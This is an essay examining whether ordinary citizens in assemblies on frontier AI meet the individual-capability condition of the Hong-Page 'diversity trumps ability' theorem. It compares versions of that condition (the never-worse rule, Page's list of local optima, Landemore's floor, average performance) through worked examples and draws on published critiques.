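# Are ordinary citizens capable enough to judge AI catastrophe? The individual-capability condition in diversity-beats-ability arguments

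## Background: group search, majority voting and citizen judgment of AI

Under certain conditions, a team of randomly chosen problem solvers does better than a team of the individually best ones. This result is known as the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, and one of its conditions is that every problem solver be individually capable. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Political theorists have since used the theorem to argue that a large and varied body of ordinary citizens can decide better than a small body of experts or politicians. The best known of them is Hélène Landemore of Yale University, who now wants citizens' assemblies to help govern frontier AI, the most powerful AI systems in development.

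A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people, broadly representative of the population, to weigh evidence and agree on recommendations about a public issue. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports over 1,000 such assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide so far. An assembly on frontier AI would have to consider AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Nobody has lived through such an event, so it is far from obvious that lay people are capable of judging it in the sense the theorem requires.

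### Three deputies and four cities

Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, explains the theorem with an invented case. Three deputies of the French parliament have to pick a city for the trial of a new government programme. On a scale from 0 to 10, the objective value of each city for the trial is 7 for Marseille, 8 for Paris, 9 for Grenoble and 10 for Caen.

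The four cities are the solution set, all the answers the group could give. The value function gives each city its score. Every deputy has a search rule for moving from one answer to another. Hong and Page call this rule a heuristic and treat it in their proof as a mapping from answers to answers. A city is a local optimum for a deputy if that deputy's search stops there, having found nothing better. A deputy's floor is the value of the worst city where that deputy's search can stop.

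| Deputy from | Local optima | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calvados | Marseille (7), Caen (10) | 7 |
| Corrèze | Paris (8), Grenoble (9), Caen (10) | 8 |
| Pas de Calais | Grenoble (9), Caen (10) | 9 |

Landemore supposes that each deputy is more likely to get stuck at the bottom of the list than to think of Caen. The deputy from Calvados may believe that only a big city will do, and so opens with Marseille. The deputy from Corrèze likes the idea of a big city but says Paris is a better one. The deputy from Pas de Calais objects that Paris is expensive and that a moderately sized city would make just as good a testbed, and suggests Grenoble. The deputy from Corrèze agrees. The talk of moderately sized cities then makes the deputy from Calvados think of Caen, which is better than Grenoble and less polluted. Nobody can improve on Caen, so the group stops there. Alone, the three would probably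 have offered cities worth 7, 8 and 9.

The formal counterpart of this conversation is relay search. Each member starts from the answer where the previous member stopped, and the turns go round until nobody can improve the answer. It follows that a group can only stop at an answer that is a local optimum for every member, and Caen is the only city on all three lists. (Landemore's dialogue is a little looser than the mathematics. On a strict reading the deputy from Calvados would go straight from Paris to Caen, because Paris is not one of that deputy's stopping points. The group ends up in the same place.)

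Changing the group's members can change the result. Without the deputy from Calvados, who has the lowest floor of the three, the other two can both stop at Grenoble and never reach Caen. Three copies of the deputy from Pas de Calais, who has the highest floor, can also stop at Grenoble. Landemore notes that if a group's members all think exactly alike, how long they talk makes no difference.

A low floor is also compatible with a good average. Hong and Page measure individual ability by this average, which is the expected value of a person's stopping points over all the answers where the search might begin. Suppose the search is equally likely to begin at any of the four cities, and a deputy with more than one better stopping point available moves to the lowest of them. The deputy from Calvados stays at Marseille if the search begins there and otherwise ends at Caen. The deputy from Pas de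 Calais ends at Grenoble from everywhere except Caen. Both deputies average 9.25.

None of the deputies thinks of the best city at the start, but the story assumes that each of them recognises a better city as soon as somebody names it. Landemore calls this assuming an "oracle" that reveals the value of any proposed solution accurately and with little effort. The oracle might be a machine, a person or an inner intuition. Without an oracle, the deputy from Calvados could have heard "Paris" and still insisted on Marseille.

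### The Hong-Page result and its conditions

Hong and Page introduce their question with a hiring problem. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard task, and the scores run from 60% to 90%, "so that they are all individually capable". It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random 20 are the better team, though the top scorers are the intuitive choice.

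They first ran computer simulations. The solution set was a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 would look one place ahead and move there if the value was higher, otherwise try four places ahead, then eleven, and stop once none of the three led to a higher value. There are 1,320 such solvers. In one representative run, the best of them averaged 87.3 when working alone and the worst 84.3. In relay search, the ten best solvers reached 93.2 and ten random ones reached 94.7. Over 50 runs, teams of the best solvers averaged 92.56 and random teams 94.53. The gap narrowed to about one point in teams of twenty, because a larger team of top scorers is more varied.

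In that run, only three points separated the best solver from the worst. The simulation therefore shows that variety can outweigh small differences in ability, but it does not show what happens when some solvers are very bad.

The theorem explains the pattern. As a random team grows, the chance that its members share any stopping point other than the best answer approaches zero, so relay search takes the team to the best answer. Top scorers, however, become more alike as the pool they are drawn from grows. In the simple version of the proof they are copies of a single solver, and since no solver can always find the best answer alone, a team of copies can't either.

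Page restated the conditions for a general audience in a 2007 book, and Landemore explains them as follows.

- The problem is difficult. If one person could always solve it, there would be no need for a group.
- The problem solvers are capable. Landemore's gloss is "relatively smart (or at least not too dumb)": their local optima must not be too low, or the group could get stuck far from the best answer.
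- The problem solvers are diverse. For every answer except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it. The best answer itself must be obvious to all of them once they think of it.
- The team is reasonably large, more than a handful of people, and comes from a large pool. Otherwise a random team might be no more varied than a team of the best.

The doubt about whether ordinary citizens can judge AI catastrophe concerns the capability condition. Hong and Page's version of this condition is not equivalent to Landemore's.

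The other main argument for having many judges is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. According to the theorem, if voters choose independently between two options and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The jury theorem applies to counting votes, whereas the Hong-Page theorem applies to people who improve on each other's answers.

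### From problem solving to random selection

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), Landemore divides democratic decisions into deliberation, in which people identify problems and propose solutions, and a vote that picks one of the proposals. She treats deliberation as problem solving, where diversity matters more than individual ability. She sees voting as closer to collective prediction, where diversity and ability matter equally because counting votes does nothing to weed out bad ones. If most voters share the same prejudice, the majority will amplify it. She illustrates deliberation with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's vague doubt leads the others to re-examine a guilty verdict they had been ready to give. She concludes that a little cognitive diversity "can compensate for a lot of individual incompetence". Because the film is fiction,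 it can illustrate this claim but is not evidence for it.

*Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* describes a real case from New Haven. Residents of the Wooster Square neighbourhood wanted to stop muggings on a bridge to downtown. They organised block watches, and the police parked a car nearby in the evenings, which deterred muggers only while it was there. Someone proposed lighting the bridge, but a city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights complicated. Someone else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, and another participant suggested federal stimulus funds. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and as of November 2010 Landemore knew of no further muggings there.

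Landemore presents this as a case of non-experts doing better than the police, who kept to the methods they knew. That seems fair, although the technician and the accountant were experts too, and the residents needed both of them to rule out ideas that would have failed. The case was also easy for a group because the participants shared their goals and anyone could find out whether a remedy had worked by counting muggings. Landemore is explicit about the shared goals, and says that a diversity of values would have harmed the search.

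She then extends this argument to choosing representatives by lottery. Because people think differently, a bigger group will usually contain more ways of thinking. She turns this into a "Numbers Trumps Ability" theorem, though she grants that its empirical assumption will not always hold. Past a certain size, however, deliberation becomes chaotic, so a smaller body has to stand in for everyone. Elections tend to fill that body with similar people, since candidates are richer and more educated than average and probably share some personality traits. A lottery does not raise the members' average ability, but it reproduces the variety of the whole population in miniature, which makes it the better method if variety matters more than ability.

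Landemore states the capability condition as a premise when she introduces the case for lotteries, "assuming that on average the citizens" meet "a minimal threshold of individual competence". This is weaker than a requirement on each member, since a group can meet the threshold on average even if some members fall far below it. She calls the whole argument purely a priori and says that more work would have to show whether its assumptions hold in real democracies, although she also thinks, against many critics, that the evidence from existing assemblies is encouraging. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, the corresponding premise is that voters are "minimally sophisticated" relative to the questions at hand. On that wording, a person can be capable on electoral reform but not on AI, so a good record of assemblies on other subjects doesn't settle whether citizens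 are capable enough to judge AI.

Landemore's own defence of lotteries also makes the argument harder to apply to AI. She prefers a lottery to deliberately picking people who think in unusual ways because a legislature can't know which problems it will face over several years, and so can't know whose ways of thinking it will need. But she concedes that if the problems were known in advance, it would generally make sense to over-represent unusual perspectives on them. An assembly on frontier AI has a single subject, known in advance. Landemore sets aside the possibility of a separate assembly for each issue, so her defence does not cover this case. A lottery might still be the right choice for an AI assembly, on grounds of fairness for example, but the argument from unpredictability supports it much less than it supports a randomly selected parliament.

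### The 2026 proposals for AI

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for including randomly selected citizens in AI governance in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The idea has been influential. *AI and Democratic Publics*, which is critical of it, identifies random selection and deliberation as the two lines of inquiry that much prominent research on AI and democracy pursues.

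In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a fuller plan, starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots because nothing else would be fast enough. Live online deliberation with AI facilitators would follow, and then local and national assemblies that feed into a global one. The consultation would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. People can answer questions about their own wishes without being good at assessing danger. But Landemore also claims that the slower stages would improve accuracy by adding "a wider range of minds to catch what a narrower one would miss". This claim relies on the diversity argument, so the capability condition applies to it.

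The following month, a political dispute began over the pace of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators employee-like access to its systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The public seems to be closer to Amodei. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls show what people would prefer but can't show whether they have judged the danger well.

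Landemore and Tang (2026) responded to the dispute on 23 September in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and is now its cyber ambassador. They propose a citizens' assembly representing the diversity of humanity and independent of both the AI companies and national governments. They start from the claim that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because they are in two races, one inside the other. American companies fear each other, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules.

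Landemore and Tang deny that either race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. They compare both to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and would leave only out of fear that someone else will leave first. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for a temporary lead over rivals. If this comparison is right, the players need assurance that the others are holding back too, rather than coercion. That assurance requires verification and a witness all the parties find credible. Outside evaluators can supply some of the verification, but if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds, a rival company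 has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less.

The stag-hunt argument depends on the body's independence. If a body has members from all over the world and answers to no company or government, the US and Chinese governments will find it hard to dismiss as a tool of the other side. That would be true even if its members were mediocre problem solvers, just as a notary can witness a signature without being able to judge the contract. So the argument could succeed even if the capability condition failed.

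It supports only part of the claim in the essay's title, however. Setting a pace is a different job from witnessing that everyone is keeping to it, because some paces are better than others and the assembly has to find a good one. The assembly also needs to understand what the evaluators tell it, or its assurances will be worth little. Landemore herself treats expertise as an open issue. It was among the "hard questions" at the end of her October conversation with the lawyer Kevin Frazier in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Landemore, 2026).

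### What lay judges of AI catastrophe might have to do

How much capability an assembly needs depends on its task, and three tasks are easy to run together.

The members might have to say whether a danger is real, for example whether AI systems could escape human control. This question has two possible answers, so the jury theorem is the natural model for it. The theorem's result depends on whether each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

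Citizens might have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within some period. Landemore's account of collective prediction fits this task best. If people rely on different considerations, some will guess too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel in the average unless everyone makes the same mistake.

Or they might have to choose a policy, such as pausing development, licensing it, slowing it under inspection, or leaving it alone. This task is the closest to Hong and Page's model, since there are many possible answers and one member can improve on another's proposal. But an assembly has no single value function to search with if some members care most about extinction and others about jobs or national power. Landemore accepts that some political conflicts are choices between equally legitimate claims, with no best answer.

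Some proposals limit assemblies to evaluative judgments of that kind. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before any emergency to set limits on what officials may do, or review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Neither task requires members to work out why an AI system malfunctioned.

This division of labour is attractive, but I doubt it removes the need for factual judgment. Whether a two-year pause is a good policy depends heavily on whether the chance of catastrophe without it is one in ten or one in a million. An assembly could leave that estimate to experts, but if the experts disagree by that much, the members still have to decide which of them to believe before they can say which policy is better.

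## Which version of the condition to apply

Whether a citizen counts as capable depends on how the capability condition is worded. Hong and Page use one version in their theorem and another in their hiring example. Page (2007) changed the formal version when he explained the theorem to managers in *Making the Difference*, and Landemore added her own gloss. *The Logic of Diversity*, an article about the research, states a weaker condition than any of these.

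| Source | What each solver must be like | What the wording restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and Page, theorem | From any start, finds "a weakly better solution"; the local optima "can be enumerated" | The direction of each move |
| Hong and Page, hiring example | Scores between 60% and 90% on a test of the task | The overall score |
| Page | The local optima "can be written down in a list" | The number of stopping points |
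| Landemore | The local optima are "not too low" | The worst stopping point |
| *The Logic of Diversity* | On average, does a little better than chance | The average stopping point |

A person can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as two extreme solvers illustrate. One replaces every answer with the worst one available, and the other never changes an answer.

### The never-worse rule

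The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, writes out the formal assumption in symbols. Let X be the solution set, V the value function and φ a solver's search rule, so that φ(x) is the answer where the solver stops after starting from x. For every x in X, two things must be true:

V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x)

φ(φ(x)) = φ(x)

The first line is the never-worse rule, which means that the solver never replaces an answer with a worse one. The second line means that a solver who searches again from where they stopped will stay there. This has little to do with ability, but it has the odd consequence that ten copies of one solver can do no more than a single copy. Thompson calls this an artificial restriction because ten real people could divide up the work.

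"Weakly better" includes answers that are equally good, so solvers can keep changing answers without improving them. Thompson gives an example with four answers worth 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. One solver moves from the second answer to the third, and another moves from the third back to the second. Neither makes the answer worse, but they can alternate between these two forever without reaching the best one. She fixes this by assuming that no two answers have the same value, so that every change a solver makes is an improvement.

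*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) describes the theorem's assumptions as "fairly weak" in this context. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) calls the never-worse rule "everywhere ability", which sounds demanding. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the rule is much harder for some people to meet than for others.

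For a solver who never changes any answer, φ(x) is always x, so no answer gets worse and both lines of the assumption are true. This solver could know nothing about the subject, and a search that starts from the worst answer in the set would end there.

The formal assumption requires that a person never make an answer worse, whatever answer they start from. A member of an AI assembly who sits through the whole discussion and accepts whatever proposal is on the table meets this condition. Someone who improves 99 answers out of 100 and worsens the last one does not. That person might be the most useful member of the assembly, but is excluded for once talking the others out of a good inspection scheme and into a worse one.

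The never-worse rule poorly describes what most people mean by "capable". In the theorem, most of the competence comes from the diversity condition, which guarantees that somebody in the pool can improve on any given answer except the best. The never-worse rule only ensures that other solvers don't undo the improvement.

### Page's list of local optima

Page calls his version the Calculus Condition. The value of each answer can be pictured as the height of a point in a landscape. Calculus gives the slope at any point, and the slope is zero at the top of a hill. People who know calculus can therefore find the hilltops, or local optima, and they get stuck in only "a reasonable number of places". Page concludes from this that if the local optima can be written in a list, "all problem solvers are smart".

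Knowing "calculus" here means having the right tools for the problem. Page says that nobody should put a group of anthropologists and economists in a physics laboratory and hope for cold fusion. Economists don't know "calculus" when the subject is physics, he writes, but they probably do when the subject is tax policy. Elsewhere in the article he says that diversity matters more than ability above an "ability threshold", but he doesn't say where that threshold is.

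The list requirement does not express the sensible idea that people need relevant tools. A finite problem has only finitely many possible answers, so anyone's local optima can be listed, and even the anthropologists in the physics laboratory would meet the requirement.

The requirement does exclude some people when the answers form a continuum, such as every possible speed limit between two values. Somebody who gets stuck at every point has too many local optima to list, even in an infinitely long list. But the requirement still doesn't depend on how good the answers are. The calculus analogy has the same gap, since the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill.

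Romaniega makes the objection with the first of the two extreme solvers, who replaces whatever answer they hear with the worst one. Their list of stopping points has only one entry, so they satisfy the list requirement as easily as anyone could, yet Romaniega calls this solver "the worst agent conceivable". The solver breaks the never-worse rule from every starting point except the worst answer.

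A defender of Page could reply that nobody "gets stuck" in this way, because people stop when they can see nothing better, whereas this solver keeps moving to worse answers. Hong and Page's general definition of a local optimum supports the reply. It says that an answer is a local optimum if none of the alternatives the solver considers has a higher value. Under that definition, a person whose only idea is the worst answer would reject it each time and keep their current answer.

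But then Romaniega's solver becomes the other extreme solver, the one who never changes anything. In a finite problem, that solver's list contains every possible answer, including the worst. The list is valid even though the solver isn't smart. The reply defends the never-worse rule but not Page's gloss.

Romaniega also complains that Page's four published conditions omit several assumptions the proof needs, including the never-worse rule and the absence of ties, and that Landemore repeats the omissions. Critics have also found her wording of the conditions loose. Some looseness was probably unavoidable, because the original conditions depend on technical details of a search model that have no exact equivalents in plain English. Omitting the never-worse rule is more serious, because a reader who checks only the four published conditions could approve a group whose members regularly make good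 answers worse.

Page replied to Thompson, but about a different condition. In the reply that Romaniega quotes, he says her counterexample with the tied answers violated his diversity condition. He does not defend the step from "can be written in a list" to "smart" in that reply.

### Setting a minimum for the floor

Landemore's wording is more relevant to someone choosing an assembly, because it concerns the quality of the answers people get stuck on. Its weakness is that "not too low" is very vague.

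In a finite problem, the condition excludes nobody if it says only that no solver may get stuck on an arbitrarily poor answer. Each solver has finitely many stopping points, so there is a lowest value among them. A solver could get stuck on arbitrarily poor answers only if, for any bad answer, there were a still worse one where the solver might stop, and that would take infinitely many answers. The phrase has no content until someone chooses a number c and rules out getting stuck on answers with values below c.

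In symbols, a solver's floor is:

floor(φ) = the minimum of V(φ(x)) over all x in X

Landemore's version of the capability condition then becomes:

floor(φ) ≥ c

Her four cities show how much depends on c. The table adds three invented deputies to her three, with averages calculated as before.

| Deputy | Keeps the never-worse rule? | Stopping points | Floor | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
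| Calvados | Yes | 2 | 7 | 9.25 |
| Corrèze | Yes | 3 | 8 | 8.75 |
| Pas de Calais | Yes | 2 | 9 | 9.25 |
| Always says Marseille | No | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Never changes the answer | Yes | 4 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Always says Grenoble | No | 1 | 9 | 9 |

If c is 7, all six deputies pass, including the two extreme solvers. The condition can't exclude anyone at that level, because every solution in the set is worth at least 7. If c is 8, both extreme solvers and the deputy from Calvados fail. If c is 9, the deputy from Corrèze fails too. An organiser who picks c after seeing the results can therefore declare almost any group capable or incapable.

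The deputy who always says Grenoble shows that a high floor is not enough either. This deputy never ends up below 9, but if a colleague proposes Caen, they will replace it with Grenoble, which is worse. The deputy who never changes anything follows the never-worse rule but has the lowest possible floor. The two requirements are independent, so a group's organiser has to check them separately.

Landemore wants members to have decent local optima so that the group doesn't get stuck far from the best answer, but strictly speaking her diversity condition already ensures this. If the best answer is the only one on which everyone gets stuck, and nobody makes answers worse, the group can't stop anywhere else, however bad some members' local optima are. The quality of those optima matters when the team actually chosen doesn't meet the diversity condition. A real assembly might easily fail to meet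 it, since even if somebody in the country could improve on a bad proposal, that person may not be a member.

Romaniega has a further objection to the phrase "relatively smart". He builds a rival model in which the members of a diverse group lose only a tiny amount of ability. They are still relatively smart by any ordinary standard, yet the abler, less diverse group does better. His model also changes other things, such as letting two members counter each other's suggestions until the discussion deadlocks, so the lower ability alone doesn't cause the reversal. He does not claim that his theorem tells us anything about society. Still, his example is a good reason not to check a mathematical assumption by asking whether people seem reasonably bright.

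### Average performance and the circle simulation

The remaining versions concern averages or overall scores. The formula for Hong and Page's measure of ability is:

average(φ) = the sum of V(φ(x)) × ν(x) over all x in X

Here ν(x) is the probability that the search begins at x. The average depends on how often a person ends up with a bad answer, while the floor depends only on how bad their worst answer is. In the table, the deputy from Corrèze has a higher floor than the deputy from Calvados but a lower average.

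The scores in the hiring example, like any overall score, can hide how serious an applicant's errors are. Suppose two applicants each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first is nearly right on the questions she misses, while the second makes errors that would wreck the project. They get the same score unless the marking reflects the size of the errors. A score of 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing what an applicant would score by guessing.

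Solvers are easier to compare with random guessing in the circle simulation, where a point picked at random was worth 50 on average. Even the worst solver in the representative run averaged 84.3, far above chance.

The design made it almost inevitable that every solver in the pool would be capable, as measured by its average. A solver moved only to better points and stopped only when none of its three steps led to one. Its stopping point was therefore the best of four random draws, and the best of four draws between 0 and 100 is 80 on average. The solvers' averages were higher still because more searches tended to end at the better stopping points.

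This matters for the version in *The Logic of Diversity*, which calls agents with weak heuristics "diverse but inept" and says that together they will beat a single strong solver. The simulation contained no inept agents in that sense. Even the small gap between its best and worst solvers was partly accidental. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the best performers might be better described as the luckiest, because their steps happened to suit one random landscape.

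Within such a pool, random teams reliably beat teams of top scorers. Grim and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 new landscapes with teams of nine. The random teams averaged 94.82 and the teams of top scorers 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time.

The floors in the simulation appear to be far below the averages. Hong and Page do not report them, but the design allows an estimate. A point is a local optimum for a solver if its value is higher than those of the three points the solver can reach from it, which happens one time in four. Each solver therefore has about 500 local optima among the 2,000 points. Most have high values, but among so many a few will be very low, because a poor point occasionally has three even poorer ones within reach. A short probability calculation puts the lowest at around 19 for a typical solver.

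A solver that averages 85 will usually have a floor of about 19, far below 50, the average value of a random pick. It rarely ends up that low, and fewer than one start in twenty ends below 50. But if Landemore's "not too low" meant a floor of at least 50, almost the entire pool would fail, including the best solver. The random teams still did well because when one solver got stuck, a teammate with different steps could usually move on from that point. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half of the cases, the members of a random team had all twelve possible steps between them.

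A low floor therefore shows only that there is at least one starting point from which a person needs help, and that person may still be useful to a group.

The simulation also cannot show how much capability the theorem requires, because, as Thompson notes, it generally does not meet the theorem's assumptions. It satisfies the never-worse rule, since solvers only move to higher values, but not the diversity condition. The longest step is twelve places, so a point that beats the next twelve points will trap every solver in the pool. One point in thirteen does this, or about 154 points on the circle, and only one of them is the best answer. These traps are also why the random teams levelled off at around 95 and did not reach the top.

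### What each version is good for

The never-worse rule is the right version for deciding whether the Hong-Page theorem applies to a group. If members sometimes replace an answer with a worse one, the proof no longer guarantees anything, though the group might still do well for other reasons. Checking the rule requires comparing the answer a person started from with the one they moved to and judging whether the second was at least as good, so a single answer given at the end of a discussion isn't enough.

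The list requirement is useful in the mathematics of infinite solution sets, but not in choosing people. The part of Page's version worth keeping is his informal point that people's tools have to suit the subject.

Average performance suits work made up of many separate decisions, where mistakes are tolerable and good answers can make up for bad ones. It is also much easier to estimate than a floor, because a random sample of starting points is enough. An average close to that of a random pick is a warning sign. In the city example, the deputy who never changes anything has such an average, yet passes the never-worse rule.

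For AI catastrophe, the floor is the better measure of individual capability. A society that loses control of its AI systems would get no second decision to average with the first, so the worst answers a person might settle on matter most. The never-worse rule should also apply, to rule out the member who always says Grenoble.

The organisers would have to fix c before testing anyone, and justify the number. One candidate is the value of the policy that would be in force if the assembly had never met. A member whose floor is below that value could, from some starting point, settle on something worse than that policy. The circle simulation suggests that many useful group members would fail this demanding test. Failing would be a reason to ask whether the rest of the group can reliably move such a person off a bad answer, but not automatically a reason to exclude them.

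A claimed floor is also easier to disprove than to confirm. If someone settles on a disastrous policy in a test, their floor is no higher than the value of that policy, but someone who does well from ten starting points could still settle on a worse policy from an eleventh that nobody tried. A random sample of starting points is therefore a poor test of the floor. The test should start from the proposals most likely to trap people, such as a reassuring plan from an AI company that leaves out the main danger, or a strict-sounding ban that nobody could enforce.

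## What one weak member does to the group

If capability means having a high floor, a group needs only one capable member, provided that everyone follows the never-worse rule. A member who breaks that rule on even one answer can keep the group from ever settling, and that member may be the group's best individual problem solver.

### How one high floor protects a group

Relay search can stop only at an answer that is a local optimum for every member. Hong and Page point out that this holds for any other way of working together, because a group is not stuck while any member can still improve the answer.

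Call the answer where the group stops s. Every member leaves s unchanged, so s is one of each member's own stopping points, and no stopping point is worth less than that member's floor. For each member φ:

V(s) = V(φ(s)) ≥ floor(φ)

This is true of all the members at once, so the group's final answer is worth at least as much as the highest floor among them, however low the other floors are. In Landemore's story, the deputy from Pas de Calais has a floor of 9, which guarantees that the three deputies do no worse than Grenoble.

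The derivation assumes that the group eventually stops. If there are no ties, the never-worse rule ensures that it does, because a finite set of answers allows only a finite number of improvements in a row.

An example with six answers shows how much a group can add to this guarantee. The table shows where each of three members, P, Q and R, moves from every starting point.

| Answer | Value | P moves to | Q moves to | R moves to |
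| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | c | a | a |
| b | 20 | c | b | b |
| c | 40 | c | c | e |
| d | 60 | d | d | e |
| e | 80 | f | e | e |
| f | 100 | f | f | f |

P gets stuck on c, d and f, so P's floor is 40. Q never changes the answer and R gets stuck on a, so both have a floor of 0. Q's average is 50, the same as picking an answer at random. The derivation guarantees this group only 40, but the group always reaches f, because f is the only answer on which all three get stuck. Starting from a, for example, P moves the group to c, R moves it to e, and P moves it to f.

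The protection depends on how the group ends its discussion. Suppose P sits with two copies of Q, and the group is considering a. In relay search, P takes the group to c. But if a majority can end the debate, the two copies of Q can vote to stop at a, which is worth 0, so P's floor of 40 no longer protects the group.

Romaniega finds a related contradiction in Landemore's work. Under the theorem's conditions, a group always reaches unanimity, yet Landemore writes that deliberation "rarely produces unanimity". She could reply that the theorem describes an ideal that real assemblies only approach. But if members still disagree when an assembly closes, at least one of them would have changed the answer again, so the floor guarantee does not cover the result.

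### Capable members who get stuck together

Now take two members who both move a, b and c to d and leave d, e and f alone. Each has a floor of 60 and an average of 70, which beats P, Q and R on both measures. But because the pair has no diversity, a search that starts at d or below ends at d, with a value of 60, and adding more copies would not change that.

Adding P doesn't get the pair off d, because P is stuck there too. Adding R moves the pair from d to e, and the group ends at 80. R is worse than P on both floor and average but more useful to this pair. With both P and R, the group reaches f.

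Hong and Page also conclude from their model that a person's expected contribution depends on who else is working on the problem, so test scores and college grades may predict it less well than how differently that person thinks. An organiser who rejected everyone with a floor below 50 would keep the pair who stop at d and turn away P, Q and R, including the two who can find the best answer together.

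### One breach of the never-worse rule

W is like Q, except that W mistakes b for an improvement on e and so replaces an answer worth 80 with one worth 20. Suppose W joins P and R, and the search starts from b.

| Turn | Order P, R, W | Order R, P, W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P moves b to c | R leaves b |
| 2 | R moves c to e | P moves b to c |
| 3 | W moves e to b | W leaves c |
| 4 | P moves b to c | R moves c to e |
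| 5 | R moves c to e | P moves e to f |
| 6 | W moves e to b | W leaves f |

The group cycles through c, e and b forever when the speaking order is P, R, W, but it reaches f and stays there when the order is R, P, W. Of the six possible orders, the group cycles in the three where W speaks straight after R. In the other three, P gets to e before W does.

The floor inequality still holds for any search that stops, but W's mistake means the search may never stop. A real assembly has to finish by some date. If the deadline falls at a random point in the cycle, the group is left with c, e or b, which are worth 46.7 on average. That is slightly worse than picking one of the six answers at random. Without W, P and R would have reached 100.

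The member who causes the cycle doesn't have to be a poor problem solver like W. Another member, T, moves straight to f from a, c or d, stays at b, and makes the same mistake as W at e. T averages 73.3, the highest score in these examples, so an organiser who ranked applicants by average performance would choose T first. But if T replaces W and the order is P, R, T, the group still cycles through c, e and b, because T's turn comes only when the group is at e.

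### Whether an uninformed voice only delays the result

In her half of *Debating Democracy* (Brennan and Landemore, 2022), Landemore argues that a group has no reason to keep uninformed people out. She is answering the philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends giving more political power to people who know more. In her model, deliberation filters out most bad input and bad reasoning, so one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome but will at most delay the conclusion".

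This is true of Q, though the delay can be long. P and R alone get from b to f in three turns, but a group of a hundred, with P speaking first, R last and 98 copies of Q in between, needs 101. If the assembly ends once everyone has spoken, it ends at e. In practice, people with nothing to add can pass, so the delay is usually shorter.

The claim can fail even when everyone follows the never-worse rule. Suppose one member moves a straight to f, another moves a to b, and both leave everything else alone. If the second speaks first, the group goes from a to b and stays there. The second member improved the answer, but the group ends 80 points lower than the first would have reached alone. Something similar could happen in an assembly if one member proposed a voluntary safety pledge and everyone then spent the remaining time improving its wording, when a colleague would otherwise have suggested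 licensing.

This loss can't occur if the existing members meet the diversity condition among themselves, because every sequence of improvements then leads to the best answer. Landemore's claim is therefore correct for a group that satisfies both this condition and the never-worse rule, provided the newcomer also follows the rule.

Romaniega replies that we cannot assume the theorem's conditions hold unless someone has selected the members to meet them. He adds that some uninformed members do make the outcome worse, and supports this with the "ability trumps diversity" theorem, which he proves in his rival model and which compares two groups.

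- In the ability group, everyone follows the never-worse rule. There are some answers from which all the members go straight to the best one, although this set may contain only the best answer itself. From each of the other answers, exactly one member can move the group on, and this role is spread fairly evenly among them.
- In the diversity group, there is one flawed answer. From every other answer except the best, somebody can take the group to any better answer. One member makes the flawed answer worse, and nobody makes any other answer worse.

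Romaniega also changes the procedure. The next speaker is chosen at random, and everyone has some chance of being chosen. If one member changes the group's answer and the next speaker changes it straight back, this counts as a disagreement, and the discussion ends with the restored answer.

The ability group always reaches the best answer. Its members only make improvements, so nobody ever changes an answer back, and eventually the person who can make the next improvement gets to speak. The diversity group can fail because one member may improve a poor answer to the flawed one, and the member with the blind spot may speak next and change it back, so that the discussion ends on the poor answer. Since this has some chance of happening, the diversity group's expected result is below the maximum. The theorem does not specify the size of the gap, which could be tiny.

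"Ability" has an unusual meaning here. P and R together satisfy Romaniega's definition of an ability group, even though R has a floor of 0. Only P can improve a, b and e, and only R can improve c and d. The two members with floors of 60 do not form an ability group, because neither can improve d. The theorem supports groups whose members never make things worse and can together improve every answer except the best, but it does not support a panel of strong experts who all think alike.

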